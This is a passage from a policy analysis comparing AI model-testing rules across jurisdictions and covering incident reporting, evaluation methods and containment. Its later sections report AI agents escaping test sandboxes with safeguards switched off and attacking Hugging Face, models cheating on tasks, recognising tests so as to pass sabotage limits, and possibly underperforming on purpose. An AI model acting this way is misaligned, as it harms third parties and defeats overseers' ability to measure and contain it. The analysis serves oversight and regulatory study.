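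The most detailed proposal came on 18 November from MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models or halt a release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports. Under its proposal, which the government does not have to accept, a new regulator separate from AISI could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a release.

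On 29 November AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day Burnham told MPs that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. He wants developers to disclose risks, report incidents promptly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, but no bill.

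### Whether access should be a legal right

The best argument for keeping testing voluntary is that it has worked better than one might expect. AISI tested Astra before release, while the EU's cybersecurity agency got access about a week after release. Narayan has called Britain's early access "really, really unique", shared only with the United States. Developers have little to fear from showing a weakness to researchers who cannot fine them, and they may be more guarded with a body that can.

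Britain also has little leverage. It has no frontier developer of its own, and a company that disliked a testing duty could launch there late or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures suggest that regulation in general can delay releases, but they are weaker evidence about a testing duty, since the British delays happened without one.

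The committee argues, however, that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. Mythos 5.1 is an example of the access problem. A British legal right of access might have helped if Anthropic was simply unwilling to share the model. If the US government had forbidden it to do so, Anthropic would have faced conflicting orders and presumably obeyed its own government.

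Astra is an example of the third. AISI had the access it needed and found something that the developer's headline claims did not reflect, but it could only publish the finding. A right of access would not have changed that, so the proposed regulator's power over releases matters more than its access to models. Keeping the two bodies separate might preserve some of the trust that AISI relies on, although developers would know that its findings could reach the regulator.

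### The international network

AISI also coordinates a network of government testers, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China, whose open models AISI tests, is not a member.

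The members have run joint tests mainly to improve testing methods, rather than to judge particular models. According to Korea AISI, the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led the first, which tested Meta's Llama 3 with British and Singaporean software. For the next, members translated questions into several languages, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese or Swahili. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Testing Exercise Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* covers two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The exercise used ten languages, 6,000 newly translated prompts, more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 hacking tasks for agents. A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats.

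AISI's own scores show the need for common methods. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. When it evaluated GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, it gave Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The set of tasks or the number of runs may have changed in between. Anyone who compared GPT-5.5's 71.4% with the 73% from April would have wrongly ranked Mythos Preview higher.

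Two institutes could easily differ by more than that. AISI found that models kept getting further through its simulated attack as it raised their token budget, so a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have found Mythos Preview less capable than one who allowed 100 million. A law that set a threshold on such a score would have to specify the token budget too.

The members published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 and completed their first full guidance in July, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators and covers four matters, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises:

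- how to define what a test is for and choose benchmarks to match;
- how to make results comparable, including the model's settings and the scoring criteria;
- how to improve elicitation over repeated rounds;
- how to run tests and keep usable logs.

The guidance is not binding, and the members have not agreed on what score would make a model too dangerous to release. It could still help regulators decide whether a developer's test was good enough. The EU is a member, and the AI Office could treat the guidance as evidence of the "state of the art" that Article 55 requires.

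Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish as much of their method as possible but hold back dangerous details, such as biological test questions and working jailbreaks. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole applications, which its own toolkit does. The members have not settled every question, and they plan to agree next on further practices, especially for agents.

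## The same models under each regime

Three invented developers show how differently the regimes treat similar models:

- Developer A is American, has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $10 billion a year. It has signed the EU's code of practice.
- Developer B has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and earns $200 million a year. It has also signed.
- Developer C is based outside the US and the EU and earns $300 million a year. It publishes the weights of a model it trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it has not signed.

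In this hypothetical comparison, all three models produce only text and code, and nobody has built them into a high-risk product such as a recruitment tool. A and B are available to the public as chatbots in every country, including China, where American developers rarely offer them. The table includes the New York and Illinois laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Regime | Whom it covers | What to test | Who tests | By when | Who sees the result | What a bad result triggers |
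|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A, B and C | Four set risks, plus others the developer identifies | The developer and, under the code, usually an outsider | Release | AI Office | Under the code, the developer must reduce the risk or hold the model back; the Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| California, New York | A in full, C in part | Catastrophic risks, with tests A chooses | A | Release | The public, in summary | Whatever A's own framework promises |
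| Illinois | A in full, C in part | As in California | A, with a yearly compliance auditor from 2028 | Release | The public, in summary | As in California |
| US federal government | Volunteers | Cyber, biological and chemical abilities | CAISI or the NSA | Usually before release | Officials, partly in secret | Nothing fixed |
| China | A and B; for C's model, whoever offers it to the Chinese public | 31 risks, mostly content | The provider or a hired firm | Public launch | Internet regulator | The service may not get its filing |
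| South Korea | Perhaps A and C | Risks the developer identifies | The developer | No fixed event | Science ministry | An order, if the developer broke the law |
| Japan | Anyone who sells to the government | Items on a check sheet | The supplier | Government use | The buyer | No sale |
| Singapore | Nobody | Finished applications | Whoever chooses to | No fixed event | The company | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | Cyber, weapons, loss of control | AISI, by agreement or on open weights | Often before release | AISI, and the public in part | Nothing fixed |

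### What each developer owes

Developer A has duties under almost every regime. It would send documents about one model to the AI Office, three state agencies and the Chinese regulator, and perhaps to the South Korean ministry.

Developer B has no duties under the American frontier laws, because its model used less than a third of their compute threshold. In Europe it has the same duties as A. Kodama and Chen note that the AI Office can grant a waiver, and B has a reasonable case for one. The EU's class is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, and A's model used about 17 times as much compute as B's. But B would have to show that its model is less capable, so it would probably need to run evaluations even to get the waiver.

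Developer C gets the lightest treatment relative to the possible danger. In the three American states it is a frontier developer but not a "large" one. Publishing weights counts as deployment, which the Illinois General Assembly's text defines as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". C therefore has to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. It does not have to publish any test results. Gluck says every frontier developer must provide summaries of its risk assessments, but the Illinois text requires them only from large ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, also limits the requirement to large developers.

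This would change if C belonged to a bigger group, because the $500 million revenue test includes affiliates. An independent laboratory and a large company's subsidiary could therefore have very different duties for identical models.

The AI Act's concessions for open-source models do not extend to the systemic-risk class, so C is not exempt. C can decline the code, but it must then show another adequate way of complying. The code's standard would be demanding for an open model because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so C's tests would have to measure what the model can do without them. The Commission could fine C up to €15 million, though collecting the fine could be difficult if C has no European office. It could also order C to withdraw the model, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

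So nearly all the value of testing C's model comes before release, when only the EU clearly requires it. CAISI and AISI can test the model without C's permission, but only once anyone can download it. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems, many of them open, about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. A dangerous ability that A discovers and guards against today could appear in a model like C's within a year.

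### How many models each threshold covers

| Regime | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | None, and the Commission can add smaller models | About 18 |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties | 3 |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP | State of the art, with severe potential harm | None named |
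| China | None | A service for the mainland public | 1,245 filed services, not comparable |

According to CSIS, the EU also has a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, above which developers of general-purpose models have basic documentation and copyright duties. All three developers' models would exceed it.

The figures of 18 and three come from Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, which CSIS used. CSIS infers that the state laws would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI, which is probably too few developers. The three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) all date from 2025. The list has no model from 2026, not even Mythos Preview, which outperformed every earlier model in AISI's simulated network attack. Some newer models may have needed less compute, since training methods improve. But developers of closed models mostly do not publish their compute, and the count leaves out any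 model whose compute nobody can estimate.

The state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, which outsiders can rarely see. In their guide for staff at AI companies, Kodama and Chen treat Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as subject to California's law. New York will publish a list of the large developers that register there, which should give the first official count in 2027. CSIS also misses developers like C because it describes California's law as covering only companies above the revenue threshold.

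The EU figure could be too high or too low. Some of the 18 models may not be on sale in Europe, and their makers could ask for a waiver. Other models may be missing for the same reason as in the American count.

A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, sets its thresholds by spending instead of by amount of compute. It would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks these thresholds were aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Developer B would fall under the Michigan bill if it spent just over half its revenue on computing, despite being far below the other states' compute threshold.

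### Which risks count

| Risk | EU code | State laws | China's filing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Every model | Yes | No dedicated test |
| Cyberattacks | Every model | If the model acts largely on its own | No dedicated test |
| Loss of control | Every model | Yes | No dedicated test |
| Large-scale manipulation | Every model | No | Only as unlawful content |
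| Discrimination, privacy, health | If the developer judges the risk systemic | No | Yes |
| Political content | No | No | Yes |

The EU and the American states all cover the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The federal testers concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, and AISI tests for all three risks. China's published tests largely omit them, so A could pass the tests without learning whether its model can help build a weapon.

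The regimes also differ on how severe an incident must be to count. The states count only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Earlier American bills set the figure at 100 deaths, CSIS notes, and California's failed S.B. 1047 would have included incidents that cost $500 million. The EU has no such minimum, and its definition of a serious incident includes a single death.

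Suppose A's evaluators find that its model can shift the opinions of thousands of voters by writing messages tailored to each of them. A would have to assess this ability for the AI Office, but could leave it out of its California report because it causes no deaths. In China, A's compliance would depend on whether any single message contained prohibited content. An answer that harshly criticises the Chinese government could count against A in China, but no Western regime would treat it as a safety problem.

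### Who tests, who finds out and what can stop a release

Only the EU's code requires an outsider to test the model, and it applies only to signatories and allows exemptions. Illinois requires developers to involve an outsider, but the outsider doesn't have to test the model. In Britain and at the US federal level, a government body tests the model if the developer agrees. Elsewhere, developers can test their own models, although China sets the pass marks.

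CSIS also warns that Illinois and Michigan could deter small groups of independent researchers by placing duties on the outside evaluators they require, as well as on developers. The risk is smaller in Illinois than this warning suggests, because auditing a company's compliance is a different job from researching its models. It could still matter if the same few people do both.

If A used its model internally for six months before release, it would have to send California, New York and Illinois about two confidential summaries of the risks. In Illinois, only officials with a "specific need to know" could read them. The EU's code calls for lighter tests during development, but a Commission official has said that the Act does not apply while a model stays inside its test environment. China exempts internal use. Britain and the US federal government would learn of the model only if A told them.

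No single reader has all the information, and the NSA may hold results that A's other regulators will never see. A member of the public who wanted to know whether A's model could help with a cyberattack would depend mostly on what A chose to summarise and what AISI decided to publish.

A bad result could legally stop A's launch in two of the nine rows. In the EU, the code requires A to hold back a model whose risk A itself finds unacceptable, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on sale. Whether the Commission can block a model before launch is disputed. In China, a service without a filing cannot lawfully launch, although the regulator has discretion over a failed test. Japan's government can refuse to buy the model, but it is only one customer. In the United States, the government has used export controls to take models off the market, but no law ties those controls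 to a test result.

Congress could change this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models. Their draft, still a proposal when the report appeared in September, would also override state AI laws.

### How fast a developer must report an incident

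| Regime | Most urgent cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| California | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
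| China | Immediately for the gravest incidents | Generally 4 hours for a relatively serious one |
| US federal law, South Korea, United Kingdom | None | None |

CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline, but the act's text and Latham & Watkins both give 72 hours.

The EU allows more time than New York to report many incidents but requires more information. Its code requires an analysis of the root cause, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Illinois requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

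The definition of an incident matters more than the number of hours allowed for reporting it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents escaped their test through an unknown flaw in a proxy server and searched for the test's answers, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If A's agents did the same, A would probably have five days to tell the AI Office, provided the Act applies to an escaped test model. In California, New York and Illinois, A would probably have no deadline, because no death, injury or catastrophic damage was reported. The three state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

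The deadlines also start only when the developer finds out about an incident. After the OpenAI attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and discovered three break-ins. If it hadn't looked, no deadline would have started, and no regime in the table clearly requires a developer to search its old test logs. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Commissioner Virkkunen has also linked Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators to incidents in which agents escaped control.

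### Whether the regimes are converging

The most thorough comparison of these rules is by CSIS and covers the period up to June 2026. It finds that governments agree on four measures for frontier models, which appear in all nine texts it compared: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risk. Governments disagree on which companies have duties, which models and risks are covered, and how large a harm has to be to count.

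The three developers show how the regimes differ. Developer B is fully regulated in Europe but unregulated in California, even though its model is the same in both places.

The regimes agree on less than CSIS's headline suggests. Who tests a model and what follows from the result are surely part of how to govern it, and the regimes differ more on these two points than on almost anything else. Later in the same report, CSIS finds no consensus on outside evaluators or on requiring developers to hold back a model whose risk is too high. Even on publication, the EU's code calls for less than California's law does. The overlap among the nine texts is mostly a set of documents that the developer writes.

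CSIS's sample also explains some of the agreement. It consists of six American state bills, the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. If it had included China, which prescribes the test and the pass mark, or Japan, which relies on purchasing, even the four shared measures would have looked less universal.

CSIS argues that the texts are alike because the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio supported S.B. 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another group while co-writing the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned. The same few companies lobbied on all of the texts. After California passed SB 53, New York's law and a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, quickly moved to its design, which CSIS calls a "lock-in effect." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes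 a common state model.

The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the shared measures work, because the three states adopted one text rather than arriving at the same rule independently. Their adoption mainly shows that the text could pass. CSIS itself calls the common measures a minimum, and cites a SaferAI rating in which the best company scored 34% for risk management maturity.

CSIS's conclusion that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to restrict Mythos is now out of date. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order restrictions on a model on the EU market. CSIS's own report also mentions the export-control directive of 12 June, which blocked access to Mythos for people who were not US citizens.

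### One set of tests for several regimes

Developer A could do most of its testing once. If it followed the EU's code, with strong elicitation and an outside evaluator for each risk, it could reuse the results in its summaries for California, New York and Illinois. It would have to add the states' category of crimes that a model commits on its own, and rewrite its conclusions in terms of deaths and damage. Its auditor in Illinois could check the same records. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only "modest adjustments" for Illinois before the audit begins.

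The Chinese filing needs a separate programme, with its own question bank and refusal tests. The NSA's test is also separate because its criteria are classified and A cannot run it in advance.

Timing is a harder problem than content. Suppose A wants to launch worldwide on 1 June 2027 and to give trusted partners the model on 3 May, as the June 2026 order envisages. The NSA's access could begin on 3 April. If the partners include European companies, the model probably reaches the EU market on 3 May, so an outside evaluator given the 20 business days the code suggests would have to start by 5 April. The Chinese filing takes two months on average in Beijing, so A would have to apply by 1 April. Three sets of testers would need a nearly finished model in the same week, and if any of them found a serious problem, the others would have to retest.

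No regime in the table formally accepts another country's evaluation in place of its own. The closest provision is the Illinois clause that accepts an equivalent federal rule, whether a law or a guidance document. If a developer declares that it will follow such a rule, breaking the rule violates the Illinois act, so the clause could give legal force to nonbinding federal guidance. No federal rule qualifies yet because none requires an audit, and the clause does not cover California's or the EU's rules.

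Governments might find it easier to recognise each other's evaluators than each other's results. The European Commission is working out how to score outside evaluators on competence and independence, and California must have criteria for its verifiers by 2028. If both accepted the same organisations, A could hire one team whose work both would trust, and each government could still draw its own conclusions. AISI might also count as an independent evaluator under the EU's code, because it does not depend on A for money or management. But the AI Office would have to agree, and AISI might not want regulators to use its findings as evidence.

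Recognition also carries a risk, because if every government relied on one evaluation, no second test would catch what it missed. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra revealed behaviour that OpenAI's headline figures did not show, which is a good reason for some duplication.

### What a patchwork costs and teaches

At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could lead some to withdraw from certain states. His example was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

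The frontier AI laws contain no conflict like that. Developer A can satisfy all three states' laws by following the strictest, and B has no obligations under any of them. The EU's rules do burden smaller companies, because they have no revenue test. If a full round of evaluations cost $10 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.1% of A's annual revenue and 5% of B's. The argument for sparing small companies is therefore a stronger criticism of the EU's rules than of California's. But a revenue test also exempts a company like C, whose model is as dangerous as a richer company's.

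Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, defended the states at the same event as "laboratories of democracy". His own bill, H.B. 286, differed little from other state measures. It used the familiar thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and required incident reports within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It added a child protection plan for large chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House announced its opposition.

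Another weakness of the laboratory comparison is that an experiment needs a group that does not get the treatment, but the same few companies face all the state laws. Once Illinois auditors start examining A's records, A will presumably keep better records everywhere, so nobody will be able to tell from California what would have happened without audits. The states can still learn practical things, such as what an audit costs and whether 72 hours is long enough to write a useful report.

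AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a Washington think tank's study of the three laws, makes a different case for this modest design. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a particular virology test into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring outside involvement or a minimum standard of elicitation, since neither depends on which test is current.

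Even Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under that division, frontier testing is one of the weaker subjects for state experiments. He still opposes a three-year freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Countries differ far more than states do, so comparing them could be more informative. China has tried pass marks, the EU has tried outside evaluators, and Britain has tried a state tester. But other governments can learn from these trials only if they can see the results. China does not normally publish the scores, and the EU's AI Office keeps its model reports confidential. Britain's AISI publishes more than either but, unlike them, has no power to act on what it finds.

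## What none of the regimes settles

Some problems remain open in every country, so comparing countries cannot show how to solve them. The most basic is what counts as an evaluation.

### Evaluation without a technical definition

El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that regulators treat evaluation as indispensable but leave it "deliberately under-specified". One of their examples is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which does not define the "state of the art" it requires. In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends documenting test sets, metrics and tools but does not specify how much testing is sufficient. The Food and Drug Administration asks for evidence that a model is credible for its particular use but sets no fixed performance thresholds.

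This account is accurate for the statutes but omits some details in other documents. The EU's code of practice covers elicitation, testers' qualifications and time, and China sets pass marks. But the code requires testers to match the effort of likely attackers without giving them a way to measure this, and Chinese providers write their own test questions.

None of the regimes specifies whether to calculate a model's success rate per attempt or over several attempts, and the choice can decide a result. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on its simulated network attack, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which a tester could report as a 30% success rate. But an attacker who could make three independent attempts undetected would have a 1 − 0.7³ chance, or about 66%, of succeeding at least once. If a company's risk tier began at "succeeds more often than not", the model would fall below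 it on the first calculation and above it on the second.

Test results also depend on prompt format. El Filali and Bedar explain that a model trained to expect prompts in one format may do much worse in another. A developer testing a product has good reason to find and fix a format mismatch, but has less reason to look for one in a test for dangerous capabilities, where it makes the model look safer.

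El Filali and Bedar also distinguish evaluation from risk assessment, which identifies possible harms and estimates how likely and severe they are. They warn that without evaluation, risk remains "largely declarative and symbolic". California's and South Korea's laws mainly require risk assessments, which a developer could write after very little testing.

Their paper also contains the main defence of vague laws, which is that detailed rules would soon be obsolete. Benchmarks now stop being useful within months. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once the standard measure of a model's knowledge, no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. If a 2024 statute had set a danger threshold on a particular virology exam, every new frontier model might now exceed it, and regulators would probably start ignoring the result.

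*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait leave society exposed. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own risk management, making them disclose the evidence behind it and having public bodies verify their claims, so that later laws can draw on better evidence. Three of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives reports under SB 53, so they know the subject well but some now have a stake in it.

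The argument depends on verification, which is the weakest part of SB 53 because legislators dropped the compulsory audit. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

The risk that tests will become obsolete is also a better reason for letting developers choose their methods than for letting them choose what to report. A law could allow any test and still require developers to state how many attempts the model had, which version they tested and how they scored doubtful cases. Those requirements would remain useful after a benchmark became obsolete.

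### Cheating on tests and recognising them

METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the scoring of doubtful cases can matter. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes cheated, and its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A third method gave 71 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust.

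A developer's framework might promise extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. On these figures, Sol would need them under two of the three scoring methods. If the framework did not specify a method, the developer could choose the lowest figure and argue that it had kept its promise. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that Nolan reported, OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure a model's long-range autonomy. METR's figures suggest that an established measure might not have settled the dispute.

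Counting cheating as failure can make a safety test understate a model's dangerous abilities. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were apparently looking for the answers to a hacking test. Under this rule they would have received no marks for stolen answers, although breaking into a real company is better evidence of hacking ability than most test scores. Developers could avoid this problem by reporting the results under each scoring method and comparing the highest with their danger threshold.

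A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, even if it does not cheat. In an experimental training run that OpenAI described in September 2025, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The true rate may have been higher, because testers can count only the awareness that a model reveals. This was a single run more than a year ago, so it does not establish the rate for current models.

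Such awareness can undermine a legal limit based on a test score. Suppose a rule allows a sabotage rate of 5%, and a model sabotages 10% of its coding tasks in ordinary use but none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20.6% of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 10% × (1 − 0.206), or about 7.9%, and it will fail. If it recognises more than half, the measured rate will drop below 5% and it will pass, though its conduct in ordinary use is the same. Testers could correct the figure if they knew the recognition rate, but a model may recognise a test without showing it.

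The EU's code at least requires testers to minimise the risk of deception. The three American state laws do not, so a developer covered by them could report a low sabotage rate without mentioning that its model often recognised it was being tested. If the developer knew the result was unreliable, the ban on misleading statements might apply, but a violation would be hard to prove.

Tests can mislead even when a model does not recognise that it is being tested. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. China's filing tests could miss a model that refuses a request at first but complies after the user reframes it several times.

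### Making developers defend their tests

One way for the law to deal with unreliable tests is to make developers explain why anyone should believe the results. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind the claim that a test shows an existing model to be safe:

- The testers have considered every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task could not do the dangerous thing by another route.
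- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. Testers can do more with the model than an attacker can, because they can use and further train a version without refusals while the public gets only monitored access. Open-weight models remove this advantage. When the danger is the model acting on its own, testers have to find something close to the limit of its ability, and the model may deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify assuming full elicitation in that case. A legal duty to test for weapons risks therefore has a firmer basis than a duty to test for loss of control, even though the EU's code lists both as compulsory.

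Predicting the danger of future models requires further assumptions. One is that warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does, with a large enough gap in training compute for testers to notice them. The EU's code relies on such forecasts because it calls for companies to estimate when they will exceed their current risk tier.

Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. But they also say that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would in effect impose a moratorium on frontier development. A rule that required only publication and review would still let readers of a transparency report see what the developer had assumed.

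OpenAI has since moved some way towards this idea. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It aspires for this documentation to be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. It acknowledges that new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI. None of the regimes in force requires a safety case before training continues.

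### The tests that caused harm in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber behaviour to measure the models' full capabilities, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. The agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

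The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). Accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed. HotHardware reported in July that OpenAI's security team had caught unusual activity itself, while the complaint relays OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Both could be true if the team noticed the activity but did not realise what it was.

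Agents being tested at Anthropic and AISI also acted against real organisations without permission, so state testing does not remove the danger. Commissioner Virkkunen has linked Google DeepMind and Meta to similar incidents.

OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed attacks. In one alleged incident in June, before the Hugging Face attack, models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. In another, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

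Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Pho reported that state officials had already decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The complaint's title page cites two older laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second covers public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

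The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be at most $400,000. A court might count violations differently, but an injunction that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The disclosures by Anthropic and AISI give this some support, but they do not show that OpenAI took adequate care. No court has ruled on the allegations.

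### Rules for containing a test

None of the regimes appears to set a specific legal standard for keeping a model inside its test environment. The closest provisions are these:

| Regime | Closest provision | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models in testing |
| EU code | Companies must secure their evaluations | Companies can decline to sign |
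| California, New York, Illinois | The framework must cover the risk that a model used internally gets round oversight | The developer writes its own rule |
| White House accord | Controls to stop a model hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways | Nobody can enforce it |
| South Korea | Developers must reduce risks throughout a model's life | The ministry has not named any covered model |
| China | None in the filing rules | Research and internal use are exempt |

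The lack of a containment requirement matters more as tests improve. Thorough elicitation can involve removing a model's safeguards and giving it live internet access, which makes the results more informative but an escape more dangerous. Cutting off internet access is safer, but it may make the test easier for the model to recognise. A law that requires thorough elicitation but not containment therefore increases the risk from the testing itself.

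AI Central's September blog post *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that the remedies proposed after the attack don't address this problem. It quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The proposals it reviewed included audits, testing standards, incident reports, embedded evaluators and a federal duty of care. The post's criticism is largely fair, but courts could interpret a duty of care broadly enough to cover careless testing.

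OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53 came closer. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked for monitoring of models in training or evaluation, and for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from bypassing internal security controls. The cybersecurity requirement would be a containment rule, though a general one. In Congress, the Kill Switch Act would exclude incidents during structured tests.

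The best argument against a special rule is that existing law already punishes careless testing. Bonta did not need SB 53 to sue, and the prospect of further suits gives every developer a reason to be careful. Companies have also acted on their own. HotHardware reports that OpenAI tightened the controls on its test systems, which slowed its research somewhat. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed environment, as the company's protection during research.

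But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and this one may take years. A company's published account of its safeguards is not a substitute for a rule either. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI had promised secure sandboxes and robust monitoring before July and failed to follow its own policies. A court may reject that allegation, but without a legal standard, outsiders have little to compare the company's precautions with.

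A containment rule could require developers to test the environment itself before they switch off a model's safeguards, watch the agents while they work, have someone on duty who can stop the run, and search old test logs for escapes. These requirements would not have to prescribe any particular software, and they would be less likely to go out of date than a list of hacking benchmarks.

### Testing time and the pace of releases

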